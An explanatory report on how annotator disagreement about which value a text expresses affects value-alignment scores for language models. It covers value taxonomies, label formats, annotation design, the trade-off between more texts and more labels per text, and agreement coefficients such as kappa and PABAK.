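# Value-alignment scores when annotators disagree about which value is at stake

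## What a value-alignment score compares

Value alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people value. Researchers test it mostly on language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A value-alignment score is any number that measures how closely a model's judgments about values match a human reference. That reference usually comes from annotators, people who label texts, often for pay on an online platform. Annotators frequently disagree about which value a text expresses, so a low score may come from the model's mistakes or from the labels, and the score alone does not separate the two.

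### Three measurements with one name

Value recognition is the simplest thing an evaluation can measure. It means naming the value or values that a text expresses or appeals to. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave large language models (LLMs) 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of ten values each text expressed most clearly. The correct answer does not depend on what the model prefers or on whether the situation in the text is morally acceptable. Across 20 model runs, the first choice matched the reference answer on 68.3% of texts, and the top three choices included it on 89.2%.

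Other evaluations measure which values a model favours. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, took value profiles from a 57-item questionnaire and had a model advise the people profiled. A response scores well if it stresses values in the same order as the user ranks them. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.131 for the unmodified model and 0.522 for the best personalisation method. Models can also be compared with a whole population. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and found that the advanced models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range.

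The remaining kind of score measures how often a model reaches the same moral verdict as people, for example that an action is wrong or an excuse unreasonable. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from three annotators on each of 500 items and counted how often a model matched the majority. Three leading commercial models matched it on 88% to 89% of items. The researchers treat the majority verdict as a practical point of comparison and "not as moral ground truth".

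Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. A model can spot an appeal to security and then give advice that neglects security. It can also reach the majority's verdict for reasons that no annotator had in mind.

The phrase "value alignment" is also used in at least one way that involves no human reference. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) prompt a model from both sides of a public controversy and score whether its two answers keep to one stance. They concede that a model can score well while favouring values that many people find undesirable. Because the test compares a model with itself, its result is not a value-alignment score in the sense defined above.

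### Why so much depends on recognition

A person or program has to read a text and judge whether it expresses a value such as benevolence. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's pipeline makes two such judgements. An LLM first marks which of 19 values a user's question raises. After the model under test writes its advice, a second LLM rates how strongly the advice expresses each value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The comparison with the user's profile comes after both steps. If the second LLM reads concern for all people as loyalty to one's friends, the score changes even though the advice is the same.

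The researchers compared this rater with 51 human participants over 3,060 paired ratings and found a correlation of 0.48. Some of the shortfall from 1 must come from differences among the participants rather than from the rater. Still, the published gains are based on the scores of one automated rater. When human readers judged the responses from a simpler prompting method, they rated the targeted values 0.19 points higher than in the unpersonalised responses, a real but small effect on a six-point scale.

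Other measurements also depend on which values are identified. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic judge that first detects the values in a text and then scores the text's stance towards them, so a value missed in the first step receives no stance score. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with the model Claude, reports that the same value appeared on the user's side and the model's side in 20.1% of the supportive exchanges in which the user displayed a value. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well the values were named on both sides. Identifying values is harder when the evidence is behaviour. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) test agents, which are models that act through software tools, on 4,335 tasks that set two values against each other. They call "identifying values from behavior" the central challenge,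 and they had psychologists vet which actions count as evidence for which value.

Scores for matching verdicts are a partial exception, because one can count matches without naming any values. But to infer from a match that the model and the annotators care about the same things, one has to interpret each side's reasons and recognize the values in them.

### Two vocabularies of values

Every value label comes from a list, and many current lists go back to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance and guide a person across situations. *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values by the kind of goal each expresses.

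| Value | Goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | openness to change |
| Hedonism | one's own pleasure | between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success that meets social standards of competence | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
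| Security | a safe and stable society, relationships and self | conservation |
| Conformity | holding back what would upset others or break norms | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for inherited customs and religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

The rows form a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives. For example, somebody who pursues personal success often gains status too. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict, as when pursuing success gets in the way of helping others. Chetvergov and colleagues give the example of a remark that one has to study and acquire knowledge on one's own, which has self-direction as its reference label.

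In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values and tested the division on 6,059 people in ten countries. They split security, for instance, into personal and societal security. In an earlier study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but concern for personal security did not predict it.

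*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for the longer list. Annotators read a social media post saying, in effect, that not every disability is visible. They all thought it strongly expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can conclude from another person's appearance, while others saw little humility in it.

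Schwartz has always described the circle of values as a continuum, like the colour wheel, and in 1992 he called his own partition of it "arbitrary". Two careful annotators can therefore agree about the motive behind a text and still choose different labels when that motive lies near a border Schwartz could have drawn elsewhere.

The other common vocabulary is Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs of a virtue and a vice. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, who scored models on recognising these foundations, illustrate each pair with a short post:

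- Care versus harm: grief at the sight of children separated from their families at a border.
- Fairness versus cheating: a claim that everyone deserves equal access to healthcare, whatever their income.
- Loyalty versus betrayal: a call to stand with the troops.
- Authority versus subversion: an appeal to respect one's elders.
- Sanctity versus degradation: a description of marriage as sacred.

The two lists overlap only partly. An annotator using Schwartz's list would probably label the healthcare post as universalism, and hedonism has no counterpart among the foundations. The choice of list therefore determines which answers annotators can give and which disagreements they can have.

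### From a text to a score

ValueEval, a public competition in recognising the values behind arguments, computes its scores in the usual way. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) collected 9,324 arguments for *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. Three crowdworkers read each argument and answered a yes/no question about each of 54 fine-grained values. A statistical program then combined the 162 answers per argument into 54, one for each value. The combined answers, grouped into 20 broader categories for the competition, are the reference label, and the organisers score a system by comparing its output with this label.

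Some evaluations start with labels from models instead of people. Chetvergov and colleagues had two models label each text, kept only the texts they agreed on, and then consulted human annotators. At least one of two annotators supported the models' label on 95.0% of the texts, and both did on 61.1%.

Most evaluations reduce the annotators' answers for each text to a single answer, called a hard label, which discards any disagreement. A soft label instead gives the share of annotators who chose each answer.

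One of the ValueEval arguments supports a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) report that one annotator labelled this argument universalism, while another labelled it achievement and personal security. The dataset holds only yes/no answers without reasons, but the researchers suggest that the first annotator may have thought a multi-party system gives everyone an equal opportunity, and the second that it deals with problems more effectively and so makes citizens safer.

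Suppose ten annotators each choose the one main value of this argument. Five choose universalism, three achievement and two security. The soft label gives those values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The hard label is universalism, the plurality choice. If a model answers "achievement", the scoring program marks it wrong.

The mark depends heavily on whom the researchers happened to ask. If they had drawn only three of these ten people at random, universalism would have won a majority in 50% of the possible draws, achievement in 18% and security in 7%. In the other 25%, the three annotators would all have disagreed. The model's same answer, achievement, would therefore have counted as right in nearly one draw in five.

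### Why the model's answer counted as wrong

One possible explanation is noise, meaning variation that would not recur if the same attentive person labelled the same text again. People misread, misclick and get tired. If two of the five votes for universalism were slips by people who meant achievement, then achievement should have won by five votes to three, and the model was right. For example, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues noticed that arguments whose conclusions mention values had confused some of their crowdworkers, so they checked 727 arguments by hand and corrected labels where necessary.

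The votes may equally reflect a lasting difference in reading, which would persist if the same people answered again. Epstein and colleagues argue that much disagreement about values is of this kind. They collected ratings from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts and found low agreement. Disagreement alone could be noise, as Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. But Epstein and colleagues also found that a model given a few of a person's ratings predicted that person's other ratings more accurately than ratings from other people did. Random slips can't be predicted this way, so at least part of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people, although a habit of giving high ratings could also contribute. Epstein and colleagues draw on perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators can carry information and should stay in the data and the evaluation.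 On that view, the five-three-two split is information about readers that a hard label discards. Where such splits are common, they also lower the ceiling, the highest expected score that any model could reach.

A model error is an answer that no defensible reading of the text and the value definitions supports. Annotators' votes are evidence about whether an answer is defensible, but they do not define it. For an argument that praises new and fresh ideas, "tradition" would be a clear error. "Achievement" is harder to judge. Three of the ten annotators chose it, but Schwartz defines achievement as personal success, which the argument does not mention. A strict reader could conclude that the model and those three annotators made the same mistake. Nobody in the invented count chose "self-direction", yet that value covers creating and exploring, which suits an argument about new ideas. If a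 model gave that answer, it would agree with none of the annotators, but the answer could still be defensible.

Finally, the question may be badly designed. The invented annotators had to pick one main value, but 94% of the arguments in ValueEval have at least two. The real annotator who saw achievement also saw personal security, and a forced choice would have hidden one of them. Perhaps all ten annotators would have ticked both universalism and achievement if the form had let them. In that case, they agreed about the text and differed only over which value to put first. The study of Russian texts used a forced choice among ten values, and two annotators picked the same label 62.4% of the time. That figure doesn't separate disagreement about which values are present from disagreement about which is most prominent.

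These explanations can all be true of the same text. One annotator may have chosen universalism by mistake while the other four chose their labels carefully, and the form may have been too narrow for all five. Distinguishing between the explanations requires more data, such as repeated labels from the same people or an agreement coefficient, which measures how much annotators agree in their labels.

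### Disagreement about a text is not value pluralism

Value pluralism is the philosophical thesis that there are several distinct values which do not all reduce to a single one. Monists hold that there is ultimately one, such as welfare. The annotators said only which value the argument appeals to, not whether that value matters or how much it matters beside others, so a count of five, three and two does not demonstrate pluralism.

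People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the other. Two people who both rank equality above security may disagree about which of the two values the multi-party argument invokes. Others may agree that an argument appeals to national security but disagree about whether security should outweigh privacy. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues use the conflict between security and privacy as their example of people who share values but rank them differently.

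Homayounirad and colleagues cite value pluralism as a reason to treat disagreement in morally ambiguous situations as legitimate difference rather than error. This reasoning has some force when people disagree about which value should win, but it applies poorly to labelling texts. Two monists could disagree about which value the multi-party argument expresses, because recognising an appeal to a value doesn't require believing that the value is fundamental. Pluralism would also be no less plausible if all ten annotators had chosen universalism.

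People who prize security may notice it more readily in what they read, so differences in priorities could produce differences in labels. To show this, researchers would have to measure the annotators' own values separately and compare them with the labels. Even a strong correlation would show only that people have different priorities. Researchers cannot determine from labels whether the values themselves are irreducibly many.

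## Choosing the question and the annotators

Researchers shape much of the disagreement in a dataset before they test any model. They decide what form an answer may take, how strictly annotators must follow a definition, who the annotators are, how finely to divide the list of values, and how many people read each text. Any of these decisions can create disagreement between annotators who interpret a text the same way, or hide real differences in interpretation.

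### One value, several values or a rating

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the argument that a multi-party system would bring in new and fresh ideas. Both think it appeals to universalism and achievement, but Ana finds universalism slightly stronger and Ben finds achievement slightly stronger. These readings produce quite different data under different response formats.

| Response format | Ana | Ben | Result |
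|---|---|---|---|
| One main value | universalism | achievement | disagreement |
| Every value present | universalism, achievement | universalism, achievement | agreement |
| Rating of each value, 1 to 5 | universalism 5, achievement 4 | universalism 4, achievement 5 | one point apart on each |
| The same ratings, where only a 5 counts as "present" | universalism | achievement | disagreement |

A forced choice suits researchers who want to know which value is most prominent, but it reveals little about which other values an annotator noticed. Chetvergov and colleagues used this format for their Russian texts. Twelve annotators saw one text per screen and had a guide to the definitions open throughout. On 339 of the 1,000 texts, exactly one of the two annotators chose the reference label. The other may still have seen that value and ranked it second, as Ben did with universalism.

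Letting annotators mark every value they see removes this problem but not all disagreement. The two real annotators of the multi-party argument could mark as many values as they liked, yet their labels did not overlap. They may have differed on how clearly a text must express a value for it to count, which a yes/no question leaves to each annotator.

Ratings record how strongly a value applies, so they keep more of what annotators noticed than yes/no labels do. However, one person's 3 may be another's 4, and researchers often convert ratings to yes/no labels. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model rates the importance of each Schwartz value to a text from 1 to 5. A 3 means the text mentions the value but gives it no significant role. The researchers label the text with every value that scores 4 or more, so two readers who rated a value 3 and 4 would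 produce opposite labels.

The same project had ten psychologists mark 3,000 of the assigned values as "Correct" or "Wrong". Each psychologist judged a different tenth, so the check could catch bad labels but couldn't show whether experts interpret the texts the same way. The psychologists also had no way to say that another value fitted better.

### What a forced choice conceals

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call Ana and Ben's situation "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when a single rater considers more than one answer reasonable, either because the item lacks context or because the definition is incomplete. In their terms, a rater's "response set" is all the answers the rater would accept. Ana and Ben have the same response set but give different forced choices.

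The researchers prove that forced choices generally do not determine the response sets behind them. The invented count from the previous section, with five votes for universalism, three for achievement and two for security, shows why. Each of the ten annotators may have seen only the value they chose. Alternatively, eight may have seen both universalism and achievement, with five choosing the first and three the second, while the other two saw only security. Both cases produce the same votes, but 30% of annotators would accept "achievement" as a model's answer in the first case and 80% in the second.

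According to the theorem, researchers can recover the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", which requires as many options as there are possible response sets. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: yes, no, and both. Adding a "maybe" option is therefore enough if annotators are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Ten values have 1,023 possible combinations, far too many to list as separate options, but annotators can express any of them by ticking boxes.

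To find out how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues studied LLM judges, models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Researchers usually choose a judge by its agreement with human ratings. The study used 11 existing rating tasks, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues had the models answer in both formats and sampled each model ten times per item. The human data contained only forced choices, so they had to make assumptions about people's response sets. They varied the probability that someone who chose a negative answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one.

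Guerdan and colleagues then selected judges by different measures of agreement and compared how well those judges did at practical tasks, such as filtering out toxic text. In the final version of the paper, which tested nine commercial models, they report that judges selected by forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In a toxicity task from an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

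The main cause was that models and people chose differently when more than one answer was acceptable. When some models rated a summary "not fluent", they would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time; for others, the figure was 53%. A judge can therefore accept the same set of answers as people do and still disagree with them when forced to choose one.

The 31% is a worst case under simulated human behaviour, and none of the 11 tasks concerned values. But the theorem does not depend on those simulations, and indeterminacy can arise in many more ways with a list of ten overlapping values than with a yes/no question. The remedy also needs fairly little extra data. After collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items, the researchers could estimate the missing response sets and select judges almost as good as those selected with complete information. Ticking several boxes takes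 annotators more thought, which may raise the cost of each label.

### One definition or many readings

Researchers could also make Ana and Ben agree by telling them to label a text "achievement" only if it refers to somebody's personal success. Both would then choose universalism. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. In descriptive annotation, researchers encourage annotators to give their own judgement, then treat the labels much like survey answers.

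Their experiment randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but received different instructions. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of annotators, followed by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
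|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given a short definition of hate speech agreed no more than those asked for their personal feelings, so the improvement in agreement came from detailed guidelines rather than from asking for an objective answer. Many value-labelling projects give annotators a one-sentence definition of each value, and this result suggests that such definitions may do little to make annotators interpret the values in the same way. However, hate speech is only partly a moral category, so the size of the effect may differ for value recognition.

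*MAVEN* (2026), a benchmark for values in posts that combine text and images, is closer to this report's subject. Its annotators rated six societal values, including peace, equity and democracy, from −2 to 2. For each value they could also mark 12 narrower indicators as supported, opposed or irrelevant. When eight annotators independently scored 600 items, kappa ranged from 0.757 to 0.878, while the pairs of annotators in the Russian study reached 0.582 on a related coefficient. The two studies differ in their values, materials and response formats, so the rubric can't explain all of the difference in agreement, but the result shows that people can label values consistently.

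A labelling rule can make annotators more consistent but their labels less meaningful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence. They focused so narrowly on agreement that their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Similarly, a rule that limits security to texts about crime would make annotators agree on the wrong thing, whereas limiting achievement to personal success is faithful to Schwartz.

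Researchers should choose between the two approaches based on what the score is for. Prescriptive labels are needed to test whether a model applies Schwartz's definitions correctly, or when a company wants a model to follow its written policy. Testing whether a model can anticipate how readers will interpret a text requires descriptive labels, which a detailed rulebook would distort. A disagreement under prescriptive annotation means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, but under descriptive annotation it may be a finding, so low agreement there does not by itself indicate poor data.

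Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators leave subjectivity unaddressed and end up with labels that neither survey a range of beliefs nor consistently apply one. A forced choice with brief definitions and no training risks the same fault. When Ben chooses achievement, researchers can't tell whether he misunderstood Schwartz or reported how the argument struck him.

One way to find out is to have annotators give their reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators report which guideline they applied to each text, information that ordinary annotation doesn't capture. Ben would have to point to the part of the definition he thought the argument satisfied. If he pointed to "success", the researchers would know which word to clarify.

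### From noise to an end in itself

Researchers in language technology long assumed that each item had one correct label, which annotators identified imperfectly, so they collected several labels and took a majority vote or an average. From about 2021, a growing number argued that this discards information. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for legitimate disagreement, as distinct from errors such as misclicks. Perspectivists, who treat such disagreement as information, publish individual labels, train models on the spread of answers or model each annotator separately.

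Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe how researchers have come to see annotator disagreement as useful signal rather than noise, and argue that it should also be preserved as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself. Researchers who keep disagreement only because it improves a model could drop it if it stopped helping. Xu and colleagues argue that language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs, so the data that shape them should reflect the plurality of human values whether or not accuracy improves. Where an institution needs a single decision, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and record the dissents.

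Their evidence comes from preference datasets, in which people judge which of two model answers is better. They cite an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement in over 30% of examples, with fewer than a quarter of those cases due purely to annotation error. But choosing the better answer often means deciding which value should take priority, and the argument is weaker when annotators only have to recognize which value is at stake. A society may owe a hearing to people who rank security above equality, but not to a reading that overlooks half the sentence. A better reason to preserve minority readings of a text is that they help researchers learn how people understand it.

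Kraus and Kroll object to keeping every label because, they argue, some disagreement is always uninteresting. They divide tasks into three kinds. Some, such as counting how often a name occurs, have one right answer, so any disagreement is error. Others, such as classifying images, allow good definitions but leave some real ambiguities. The third kind, such as identifying sexist or political language, requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and disagreement on these tasks is worth keeping. Even so, they recommend training, practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies to remove avoidable mistakes first.

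Value recognition does not fit entirely into any one of these kinds. A post that urges people to keep up their religion's customs almost repeats the definition of tradition, while the post about invisible disabilities requires much more interpretation. Researchers may therefore need to classify individual texts as well as tasks.

In the hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines cut the average disagreement between pairs of annotators from 26% to 6%. That 20-point drop can't be attributed to noise alone. Guidelines tell people to set aside their sincere views, so they suppress lasting differences as well as mistakes. Better training and a clearer screen are less ambiguous remedies because they reduce mistakes without telling anyone which reading to adopt.

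Some evidence also suggests that carelessness is not the main problem with value labels. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) reports a study in which the same annotators labelled the topic, values, sentiment and emotion of citizens' written reasons for their survey choices. The annotators agreed well about the topics but much less about the rest. Inattentive annotators would presumably have mislabelled the topics too. The comparison does not show whether the value definitions were vague or the annotators read the texts differently.

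### What perspectivists take for granted

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) sympathise with the movement but doubt several of its assumptions, including that demographic groups account for the differences between annotators. In one hate speech study they cite, gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not predict disagreement effectively when each was modelled alone. In another, race mattered, as did people's use of social media and whether they saw toxic content online as a problem. Researchers who record only age and gender may therefore find no pattern and wrongly conclude that the disagreement is random.

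Perspectivists also rarely say how much disagreement is acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". For the multi-party argument, most people would rule out "tradition" and allow "universalism", but it is hard to say whether "achievement" is acceptable. Researchers who never set a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable labels still end up with one, because the labels that pass their quality checks become the permitted readings. Fleisig and colleagues want researchers to set the boundary explicitly, so that others can contest it.

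Quality control is difficult for perspectivists because the usual way to catch careless annotators is to look for people who disagree with everyone else, which also removes thoughtful dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend qualification rounds, checks of whether annotators agree with their own earlier answers, and control items so clear that no attentive person could disagree about them. A post that plainly urges obedience to parents could serve as a control item for conformity, since an annotator who labels it "hedonism" is probably being careless.

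They also point out that most perspectivist studies still evaluate models against majority labels. A team may collect detailed data on disagreement, train a model on it, and then give the model no credit for minority readings.

### Choosing the readers and the list

A descriptive score needs annotators who represent the people whose readings matter. Online platforms do not supply a representative sample by default. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young. Many projects also let one person label any number of items, so a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing from survey research by defining the target population, recruiting by quotas and correcting any remaining imbalance with weights.

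Annotators' own values may matter as much as their demographics when they label values. Epstein and colleagues found that for 8 of 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. A pool of ambitious people might therefore find more achievement in the multi-party argument. Researchers can check for this kind of imbalance by giving annotators a values questionnaire.

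Annotators for a prescriptive score need to know the definitions, but they need not resemble the public. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling and ask researchers to choose a point on it openly. A psychologist may better judge whether a text meets Schwartz's definition of benevolence, while a member of the community that a post addresses may better understand what the post means. A diverse pool is still useful for prescriptive work, because guidelines always have gaps and annotators fill them from their own experience.

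Annotators also need to know what their labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code defined by those same features. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features. Annotators who suspect that a "power" label will count against a writer may similarly hesitate to use it. Researchers can reduce this risk by explaining that the label identifies an appeal to power and is not a criticism of it.

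The length of the value list affects agreement even if no annotator changes their reading. With the votes split five, three and two, 14 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators agree, or 31%. If they used Schwartz's longer list of 19 values, three of the five universalism voters might choose concern for all people and two might choose tolerance, while the two security voters might split between personal and societal security. Only 7 of the 45 pairs would then agree, or 16%.

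A shorter list of values would not necessarily increase agreement. Universalism, achievement and security belong to three different regions of Schwartz's circle, so merging the ten values into four broad groups would leave agreement on this argument at 31%. Merging would remove disagreements between neighbours such as benevolence and universalism, but it would also prevent researchers from seeing whether a model can distinguish them. Annotators could use the longer list and researchers could merge the labels afterwards to report agreement at both levels, whereas dividing broad labels would require asking the annotators again.

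### More texts or more labels per text

With a fixed number of labels, collecting more per text means labelling fewer texts. If half of a large population would choose universalism for the multi-party argument, the share who choose it in a random sample of three annotators will typically be off by about 29 percentage points. The typical error falls to 16 points with ten annotators and 5 with 100. Three labels may be enough to find a clear favourite, but they give a poor estimate of how opinion divides.

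Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study this trade-off in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then used these to simulate human ratings and the outputs of two models. One model's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's came from a distorted version. This let them count how often a statistical test detected the better model with different numbers of texts and labels.

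For a fixed total number of labels, comparisons between models were often more reproducible with fewer texts and as many as 100 labels on each. When the metric was the average distance between the model's mean rating and the human mean, the test needed at least 25 labels per text, even with 1,000 texts. When the researchers instead counted the texts on which each model came closer to the human mean, extra labels per text added little and extra texts helped more, because small errors in the mean seldom change which model is closer.

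*Forest vs Tree*, a follow-up by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), studied labels chosen from a list, which is closer to value recognition. The table shows the smallest budget they tested at which a statistical test distinguished the two models, and the number of labels per text that worked best at that budget. Accuracy compares the most common model answer with the most common human answer, while total variation compares the full spread of answers.

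| Data | Possible answers | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 labels, 1 per text | 1,000 labels, 120 per text |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | 2 | 2,500 labels, 2 per text | 1,000 labels, 140 per text |
| Chatbot safety | 3 | 1,000 labels, 1 per text | 500 labels, 80 per text |
| Job tweets, point of view | 5 | 250 labels, 1 per text | 250 labels, 40 per text |
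| Job tweets, job transitions | 12 | 500 labels, 100 per text | 250 labels, 240 per text |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise collecting more texts to test agreement with the majority, and more labels per text to capture the range of opinion. They add that the usual one to five raters are often too few. But with 12 possible answers (the bottom row of the table), even majority accuracy worked best with 100 labels per text. In simulations with artificial data, the best number of labels per text for accuracy also rose, from 1 with two possible answers to 10 with five and 80 with 12. Schwartz's lists have 10 or 19 values, so evaluators of value recognition should not assume that a few labels per text are enough, even when they score against the majority.

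However, there are reasons not to adopt these numbers as they stand. In the simulations, each artificial model answered every text many times, whereas many evaluations record a single answer. Pandita and colleagues did not validate their results on newly collected data, and none of their datasets concerned values. More seriously, 1,000 labels at 120 per text cover only eight texts, and 250 at 240 per text cover only one. So few texts can be enough in a simulation, where the worse model has the same kind of fault everywhere. But a real model may recognise security reliably and still confuse benevolence with universalism, which a single text would not reveal.

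The Russian study collected 2,000 human labels on 1,000 texts. The same number of labels could have given 200 texts ten labels each, or 20 texts 100 each. With only 20 texts, there would be two texts for each of the ten values, too few to show which values a model confuses. A reasonable compromise is to label many texts a few times and a smaller random subset many times, although neither simulation tested this design.

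## Measuring how much annotators agree

Researchers usually summarise annotators' agreement in one number. Several formulas are available, and they may give very different results for the same labels. The choice of formula matters most when a value appears in only a few texts, as many values do.

### Matches, and matches by chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers calculate the share of pairs that agree. The ten invented annotators of the multi-party argument form 45 pairs, and 14 of these agree (10 on universalism, 3 on achievement and 1 on security), so raw agreement is 0.31.

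Annotators would sometimes match even if they never read the texts. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two annotators, allows for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers calculate chance agreement by multiplying the rates at which the two annotators use each label and adding the products. Two people who each answer "yes" half the time would match by chance on half the texts (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Fleiss' kappa extends this calculation to three or more annotators by using the overall rate of each label.

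The same split among annotators can produce different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how common each value is across the whole dataset. Suppose ten annotators split five, three and two on every text, as with the multi-party argument. If all ten values were equally common across the dataset, chance agreement would be 0.10 and kappa would be 0.23. If half of all labels were universalism and the rest were spread equally over the other nine values, chance agreement would be 0.28 and kappa would be only 0.05.

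Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two annotators and simple categories, it is usually close to kappa. But alpha also works when some labels are missing, and researchers can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement to the level expected if every label were equally common. For yes/no labels that level is 0.5, so PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus 1.

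When annotators mark several values per text, researchers can use Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of values both annotators marked by the number at least one marked. The two real annotators of the multi-party argument marked three values between them and shared none, so their overlap is 0. But on a list of 20 categories, their raw agreement would be 0.85, because they would agree about the 17 that neither marked.

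| Measure | Data it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | any labels, as a plain count of matches | high whenever one answer dominates |
| Cohen's kappa | two annotators, one category per item | low or unstable when one answer dominates |
| Fleiss' kappa | three or more annotators, equally many labels per item | the same |
| Krippendorff's alpha | ratings, missing labels, varying numbers of annotators | the same |
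| PABAK | yes/no labels, reported beside kappa | can hide a failure to agree on rare values |
| Jaccard overlap | sets of values | makes no allowance for chance |

### When a value is rare

Suppose Ana and Ben each check 100 texts for the value of tradition. Each marks five texts, but they have only two in common. Each therefore marks three that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 92. They agree on the two texts they both marked and the 92 they both left unmarked, so their raw agreement is 0.94.

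Chance agreement is also very high, at 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, because Ana and Ben both nearly always answer "no". Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, while PABAK is 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. The table compares this case with a value that each finds in 50 texts, again with six disagreements. It calculates Jaccard overlap from the sets of texts they marked.

| Measure | Value marked in 5 of 100 texts | Value marked in 50 of 100 texts |
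|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.25 | 0.89 |

PABAK is the same in both columns because it depends only on the raw agreement. For the rare value, most of that agreement comes from the 92 texts in which neither annotator saw tradition. Kappa falls because Ben saw tradition in only two of the five texts where Ana did. This low overlap usually matters more for value recognition, since an annotator who never noticed tradition would still agree with Ana on 95 texts. PABAK instead measures how often annotators would dispute a yes/no label, so it isn't the corrected version of kappa that its name suggests.

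Kappa is less reliable when a value is rare because it depends on very few texts. If Ana and Ben had both marked the value in three texts instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.58. With only one such text, it would have been 0.16. Researchers who report kappa for a rare value should also give the four underlying counts, or at least an uncertainty interval.

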